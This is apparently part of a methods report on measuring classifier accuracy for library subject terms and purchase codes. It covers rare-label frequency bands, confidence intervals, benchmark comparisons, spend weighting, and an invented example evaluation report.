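As a catalogue grows, rare labels gain training examples and move into higher frequency bands, which can create a false trend. For example, a library might retrain its classifier after a year and find that recall has improved by two points for each of four terms. The boundary between rare and frequent terms is 50 training books.

| Term | Training books, year 1 | Training books, year 2 | Recall, year 1 | Recall, year 2 |
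|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | 400 | 450 | 90% | 92% |
| Microcredit | 45 | 60 | 70% | 72% |
| Barter | 20 | 25 | 40% | 42% |
| Tontines | 8 | 10 | 30% | 32% |

Microcredit is a rare term in the first year and a frequent one in the second. The average recall in each band depends on whether the library moves it:

| | Year 1 | Year 2, bands re-drawn | Year 2, bands fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent terms | 90% | 82% | 92% |
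| Rare terms | 47% | 37% | 49% |

With redrawn bands, recall appears to fall by eight points for frequent terms and ten for rare ones, even though it rose for every term. Microcredit had the highest recall of the rare terms and now has the lowest of the frequent ones, so moving it lowers both averages.

Fixed bands are therefore the right choice for measuring a trend. The library should assign every term to a band using the first training set and keep it there, with a separate group for terms added later. Re-drawn bands are better for describing the current classifier, because a librarian deciding how far to trust its suggestions for rare terms needs results for terms that are rare today. After several years the fixed "rare" band will contain some quite common terms, so it is worth publishing results for both sets of bands and the number of terms that have changed band.

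The same problem affects comparisons between classifiers with different training sets. Kähler and colleagues tested their methods on the same books twice, once with only the titles and once with the first 30,000 characters of the text. They had 951,104 titles for training but only 167,281 full texts, so many terms that are rare or absent in the full-text training set are fairly common among the titles. Comparing results on "rare terms" between the two tasks would therefore mean comparing different sets of terms.

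### Scores from a handful of examples

If a classifier gets three of a label's five test entries right, its measured recall is 60%, but that figure says very little. The usual 95% interval, 60% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 17% to 103%. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and never goes beyond 0% or 100%:

(r + z²/2n ± z · √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the measured recall, n is the number of test entries with the label, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the classifier recognises three out of five entries, the Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88%. If it recognises none of the five, the usual formula gives an interval with no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%, so five failures don't show that the classifier can never recognise the label.

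Many labels have even fewer than five. In the German National Library's test set, the terms that occur appear on an average of 2.09 books each, so differences in recall between individual rare terms would be mostly due to chance.

Pooling the rare labels solves much of this problem. If a band contains 40 rare labels with five test entries each, and the classifier gets 120 of the 200 entries right, the Wilson interval for the band's recall runs from 53% to 67%. The pooled score is precise enough to compare two classifiers or two years, but it doesn't show how well the classifier does on any one label.

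That interval treats the 200 entries as independent, but entries with the same label often aren't. In an extreme case, the classifier might get all five entries right for 24 labels and all five wrong for the other 16. There would then be only 40 independent results for predicting recall on other rare labels, and the interval would run from 45% to 74%. The bootstrap is a simple way to account for this. Developers draw 40 labels at random with replacement, keep all the entries for each, recalculate the score, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of those scores is the interval.

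Kähler and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the terms' F1 scores as a function of training frequency, which avoids the need for band boundaries. Each point on the curve is estimated from terms of similar frequency, much as a band's score is. The curve is easier to read than a table of bands but harder to compare from year to year.

### The German National Library's benchmark

A July 2026 benchmark by Kähler and colleagues shows how the choice of weights can change which method ranks first. They compared ten methods on 4,651 German academic books, spread evenly over 20 subject groups. XR-Transformer, a trained classifier, combines a fine-tuned language model with word counts. Omikuji, another trained classifier, uses only word counts. The LLM ensemble gives several general-purpose language models a few examples, asks them for subject terms and matches their answers to the library's list.

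Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. A stricter confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and the area is the average precision over all levels of recall. They also calculate a version with the weights of Jain and colleagues, in which correct and missed terms count more if they are rare, while all wrong suggestions count equally. The weights apply to the total as well as to the matches, so this version can't exceed 1.

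| | XR-Transformer | Omikuji | LLM ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full texts, plain area | 0.359 | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| Full texts, rare terms weighted | 0.307 | 0.273 | 0.345 |
| Full texts, expert rating | 0.512 | 0.525 | 0.601 |
| Titles, plain area | 0.427 | 0.395 | 0.308 |
| Titles, rare terms weighted | 0.389 | 0.354 | 0.316 |
| Titles, expert rating | 0.530 | 0.499 | 0.576 |

On full texts, XR-Transformer beats the LLM ensemble on the plain measure but trails it when rare terms count more. On titles, it leads on both measures. The training data probably explain the difference. The full-text training set contains only 67,757 of the 204,056 terms, and XR-Transformer can't assign the other two thirds. The title training set contains 193,921 terms, or 95%. The LLM ensemble can suggest any term on the list, and its scores hardly depend on how common a term is.

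Subject librarians rated each method's top five suggestions on a four-point scale, from false to very useful as a search term for the book. The score is a version of F1 that gives partial credit for useful suggestions missing from the reference labels. The LLM ensemble scored highest on both tasks, by margins well outside the 95% intervals.

The results on titles support treating missing labels and rare labels as separate problems. Even when rare terms were given more weight, the LLM ensemble scored well below XR-Transformer, but the librarians preferred the ensemble's suggestions. They gave credit for terms missing from the reference labels, which frequency-based weights couldn't do.

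The ratings also have limits. The librarians rated each method on a different set of 500 to 600 books and looked at only five suggestions per book, whereas the area covers the whole ranking. The LLM ensemble had only slightly more "very useful" suggestions than the other methods. Most of its advantage came from suggestions rated "useful" or "slightly useful", which the library's indexing rules might not allow. A library should give these ratings a lot of weight if it wants readers to find more books, but less if it has to follow the rules strictly.

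The ensemble needed about one second per title, nearly 100 times as long as XR-Transformer, and Kähler and colleagues consider this too slow for large amounts of data. Its models are now old (the largest is a version of Llama 3.1), so a current language model might do better on rare terms. A library could also use a trained classifier for common terms and the language model only for rare ones, as the ZBW is considering.

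### Rare weakness types

The vulnerability catalogue shows how little a high overall score can say about rare labels. In the test by Dixit and colleagues, logistic regression could choose only among the 100 most common weakness types in the training data, plus a category for everything else. The fine-tuned language model could write any type. Splitting their results at that limit gives two bands:

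| Weakness types | Test entries | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most common | 33,302 | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| All others | 3,023 | 0% | 7.0% |
| Total | 36,325 | 67.2% | 70.9% |

The 0% follows from the design, since "everything else" always counts as a mistake. The 7.0% is a real result, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 8%, but it accounts for only 0.6 points of the fine-tuned model's 3.7-point lead, most of which comes from common types.

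Neither system is reliable enough to label entries of rare types without review. The fine-tuned model mislabels 93% of them, and an analyst who sees only its overall accuracy of 70.9% has no reason to expect that. Logistic regression may be more useful if it puts these entries in the "everything else" category, because the team can then send them to a person. To find out, developers would need to count how many of the 3,023 entries it puts in that category and how many it assigns to a common type with high confidence.

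## What a report should state, with a worked example

A manager choosing a classifier, or deciding whether to keep one, usually wants a single number that is easy to compare between products and from year to year. Agreeing on the number in advance also stops a developer with a dozen scores from advertising the best one. Small differences may not matter for these decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, concede that a rough idea of performance is often enough to decide whether a model can go into a product. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, write that a company choosing between models mainly needs to know which is more accurate, not exactly how accurate each one is.

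Longer reports also take work that many developers don't do. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results for AI models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. They consider checklists a heavy burden and note that developers have rarely adopted this kind of documentation.

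A report should state several numbers because two classifiers with the same headline score can be good at different things. On California's random split, Gupta measured an accuracy of 45.9% for both naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour retrieval with sentence embeddings. But retrieval had a macro-F1 of 16.8%, compared with 11.3% for naive Bayes, and was also better on novel text. An office that cares about rare codes or new items should therefore prefer retrieval, but it couldn't tell that from accuracy alone.

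Kapoor and colleagues also argue that companies can often check easily whether their predictions later came true. That is a good reason to keep a report on, say, predicted clicks short, but it applies poorly to a catalogue, where nobody may ever recheck a label that the classifier assigned with high confidence.

A reasonable compromise is one clearly defined headline with about a page of detail below it. The best length is still unknown. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes comparing short and long reports to see which helps readers find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims.

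### What the published guidance asks for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a summary of one or two pages to accompany every released model. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote 21 questions about leakage, their term for flaws in the data or the split that make a model look better than it will be in use. They had found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. *REFORMS* is a checklist of 32 items, which 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. All three cover some of what a catalogue needs:

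| | Time | Sources and repeats | Rare labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Date of the model, but not of the test data | Choice of data sets and the reasons for it | Results by relevant group, which could be a frequency band |
| Leakage questions | No test data older than the training data | Duplicates, related entries and unrepresentative samples | Nothing specific |
| *REFORMS* | Collection dates of training and test data | Origin of entries and reference labels, and handling of duplicates | Number of examples per label, but no separate scores |

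Kapoor and Narayanan count related entries on both sides of a train-test split as leakage, unless the claim is about data with the same kind of dependence. A purchasing office that will keep buying the same items can therefore leave repeats in its test set, as long as it says so.

Mitchell and colleagues want a new model card with each release of a model. Their example is a program that detects toxic comments. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay", and its fifth did much better. A report on a catalogue's classifier should also give a date for the next test, because the score can change with the label distribution even if the classifier stays the same.

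Of the 22 concerns about evaluation that Dhar and colleagues listed, the ACL conference checklist addresses eight and the NeurIPS checklist six. Le recommends two further statements, which need only a sentence each: which population the result applies to, and under what conditions it would not hold.

### An invented report

The following report is invented. It describes a purchasing office that trained a classifier on lines up to June 2024 and has used it unchanged since then.

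| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | 80.0% of lines received the recorded eight-digit code (95% interval 78.6% to 81.4%) |
| Training data | 100,000 lines, 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2024 |
| Test data | 20,000 lines from 640 suppliers, 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 |
| Copy of the data | Frozen on 1 October 2026 |
| Left out | 1,200 lines without an eight-digit code |
| Seen text | 12,000 lines, 88.0% right |
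| Novel text | 8,000 lines, 68.0% right |
| Calibration | ECE of 4.0 points, with confidence too high throughout |
| Abstention | 30% of lines go to staff; 8.0% of the other 14,000 are wrong |
| Not covered | Agencies that join after June 2026 |
| Next test | By 31 January 2027, on purchases from July to December 2026 |

The frequency bands use the number of training lines per code:

| Training lines | Codes in the test set | Test lines | Right |
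|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 40 | 11,000 | 88% |
| 100 to 999 | 120 | 6,000 | 78% |
| 10 to 99 | 390 | 2,400 | 60% |
| 1 to 9 | 350 | 500 | 40% |
| None | 60 | 100 | 0% |

The office tested the same classifier a year earlier, so it can also show how the label mix has changed:

| Kind of purchase | Share, 2024–25 | Share, 2025–26 | Right, 2024–25 | Right, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies | 45% | 60% | 88% | 86% |
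| Equipment | 30% | 25% | 78% | 74% |
| Services | 25% | 15% | 68% | 66% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

### Two decisions that the headline would get wrong

The first decision is whether to look into retraining. The headline is 80.0% in both years, so a manager who saw nothing else would leave the classifier alone. But it got worse on all three kinds of purchase, and the total stayed level only because the office bought more supplies, which are easy to classify. With the old mix, this year's results would give

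0.45 × 86% + 0.30 × 74% + 0.25 × 66% = 77.4%

The score is 2.6 points lower than a year before. The office should therefore train a second classifier on newer lines and see whether it does better. The next test is also early because of this fall. At the same rate, the classifier would lose another 1.3 points in six months, although two yearly scores are weak evidence of the rate.

The second decision is which classifier to install. A developer offers a new one, and the office tests it on the same 20,000 lines:

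| | Current | New |
|---|---|---|
| All lines | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Seen text | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| Novel text | 68.0% | 71.0% |

The current classifier has the better headline figure. But if the office adds a lookup that copies the code of any line it has coded before, as SpendSide does, the classifier will receive only novel text. On novel text, the new classifier gets 240 more of the 8,000 lines right than the current one.

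### Which lines a score refers to

The 1,200 lines that the office left out are about 6% of the year's purchases, so they can't change the picture much. In Gupta's Washington data, the finest level leaves out most of the lines, because buyers often stopped before the eighth digit:

| Digits | Lines with such a code | Share of all lines | Accuracy of naive Bayes, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 914,683 | 100% | 77.8% |
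| 4 | 870,254 | 95.1% | 74.8% |
| 6 | 757,434 | 82.8% | 74.7% |
| 8 | 365,085 | 39.9% | 78.9% |

Each accuracy refers to a different set of lines. The 78.9% covers only 72,643 of the 182,546 test lines. The classifier got about 57,300 of those 72,643 right, which is 31% of all test lines. Its accuracy on the remaining lines at that level is unknown, so its accuracy on the whole test set could be anywhere from 31%, if it got all the remaining lines wrong, to 92%, if it got them all right.

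The share of lines with a full eight-digit code also depends on the period. In the chronological test set, which holds the newest purchases, 92.3% of lines have codes of at least six digits, but only 35.5% have all eight. Yearly accuracy figures at the eight-digit level would therefore cover a changing part of the catalogue.

A report should print the number of lines beside every score. Developers who compare levels only on fully coded lines should still publish the two-digit score for all lines, because the fully coded lines may be unusual. Reuel and colleagues similarly recommend labelling each AI benchmark score with its full path, from the family of benchmarks down to the split and the metric.

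### Weighting by money

An office that uses the codes to add up its spending may want expensive lines to count for more. If w is the amount on each line, then

spend-weighted accuracy = Σw over correct lines / Σw over all lines

The danger is that a few huge lines decide the result. Kish's effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, measures how bad this is:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

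It is roughly the number of equally weighted lines that would give an equally precise score. If all amounts are equal, it is the actual number of lines. For 99 lines of $100 and one of $10,000, it is

19,900² / 100,990,000 ≈ 3.9

so these 100 lines give about as much information as four. The single expensive line decides half of the score.

In Gupta's California data, spend weights reduce the test set to an effective sample of 19.9 lines. At 80% accuracy, the 95% interval would be about ±18 points. Gupta reports no intervals for these scores. The median line is $3,565, but the mean is $438,672. The 25 lines above a billion dollars account for 32.7% of the total, and the largest is $7.3 billion for "Personal Service". The amount field mixes whole contracts with ordinary purchases, so the weights don't measure the same thing on every line.

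Gupta's full results contain an example of the damage. He tested two versions of a simple classifier that picks the code whose average text is most similar to the line. The versions differ only in how many character sequences they use. Their accuracies are 25.4% and 24.4%, but their spend-weighted accuracies are 48.6% and 24.1%. Presumably the first version correctly classified a few very high-spend lines that the second got wrong.

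In Washington, where the average line is $96, the effective sample is 11,488 lines and weighting barely changes the scores. An office should calculate the effective sample size before it decides whether to weight. If the effective sample is small, the office can cap the largest amounts, but the scores then depend on the cap. It is probably better to have staff check the few dozen largest lines by hand and report ordinary accuracy for the rest.

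### Intervals when entries belong together

The standard error formula at the start of the report treats entries as independent. For the invented office, it would give an interval of 79.4% to 80.6%. But lines from one supplier resemble each other, and the classifier tends to get many of them right or wrong together. If the 20,000 lines formed 2,000 groups of ten, each entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error would rise from 0.28 to 0.89 points.

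Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers everything between these cases:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s is 1 for a correct entry and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different entries in the same group. If entries in a group tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied this correction to real results from language models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

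The bootstrap gives much the same answer if each draw takes a supplier with all its lines, and it also works for scores that aren't simple averages, such as macro-F1. The invented report's interval of 78.6% to 81.4% comes from resampling the 640 suppliers in this way. The office could also resample groups of identical texts and publish the wider of the two intervals. Gupta's intervals treat lines as independent, so he describes them as a lower bound on the real uncertainty. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are also too small, by 40% to 60%.

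Miller recommends printing the number of groups beside the number of entries, which lets readers see when a large test set comes from very few groups. With only five suppliers, resampling is unreliable too, so it is better to list the five scores.

The question determines what the interval should cover. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the office only wants to know how many of last year's 20,000 lines the classifier got right, the answer is 16,000, with no sampling error if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text. The interval matters when someone uses the 80% to predict accuracy on other purchases, but it doesn't cover changes in the catalogue.

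### Comparing two classifiers on the same entries

The current classifier leads the new one by 0.6 points on all lines. If the office had tested them on separate samples of 20,000 lines, the 95% interval for this difference would run from −0.2 to 1.4 points, and the lead could be chance. But both classified the same lines, and they mostly agreed:

| | New one right | New one wrong |
|---|---|---|
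| Current one right | 14,940 | 1,060 |
| Current one wrong | 940 | 3,060 |

As in McNemar's test, only the 2,000 lines that exactly one of them got right matter. If b and c are the numbers of lines that only the first and only the second got right, then

difference = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of 0.22 points instead of 0.40, and an interval of 0.2 to 1.0 points, so the current classifier's small lead on all lines is probably real. On the 8,000 novel lines, only the current classifier is right on 380, and only the new one is right on 620. The new one therefore leads by 3.0 points on novel lines, with an interval of 2.2 to 3.8.

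These intervals again treat lines as independent. To account for similarities between lines from the same supplier, the office can resample suppliers as before and calculate the difference between the two classifiers each time.

Readers can't calculate a paired interval from two published scores, even if each has its own interval, because it also depends on how often both classifiers fail on the same lines. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the related point that a single error bar per model generally can't support every comparison in a ranking. The report should therefore give the difference between the scores and the interval for that difference.

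When a report compares many classifiers, some differences will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined a published ranking of nine language models on 14,042 exam questions. After he corrected for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant. Only the totals were public, so he had to treat the results as unpaired. A paired test might have separated more of the models.

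An office can spare later developers this problem by publishing an identifier for each test entry and whether the classifier classified it correctly. This works even when the purchase texts are confidential, as long as later developers can run their own classifiers on the same entries or have the office run them.
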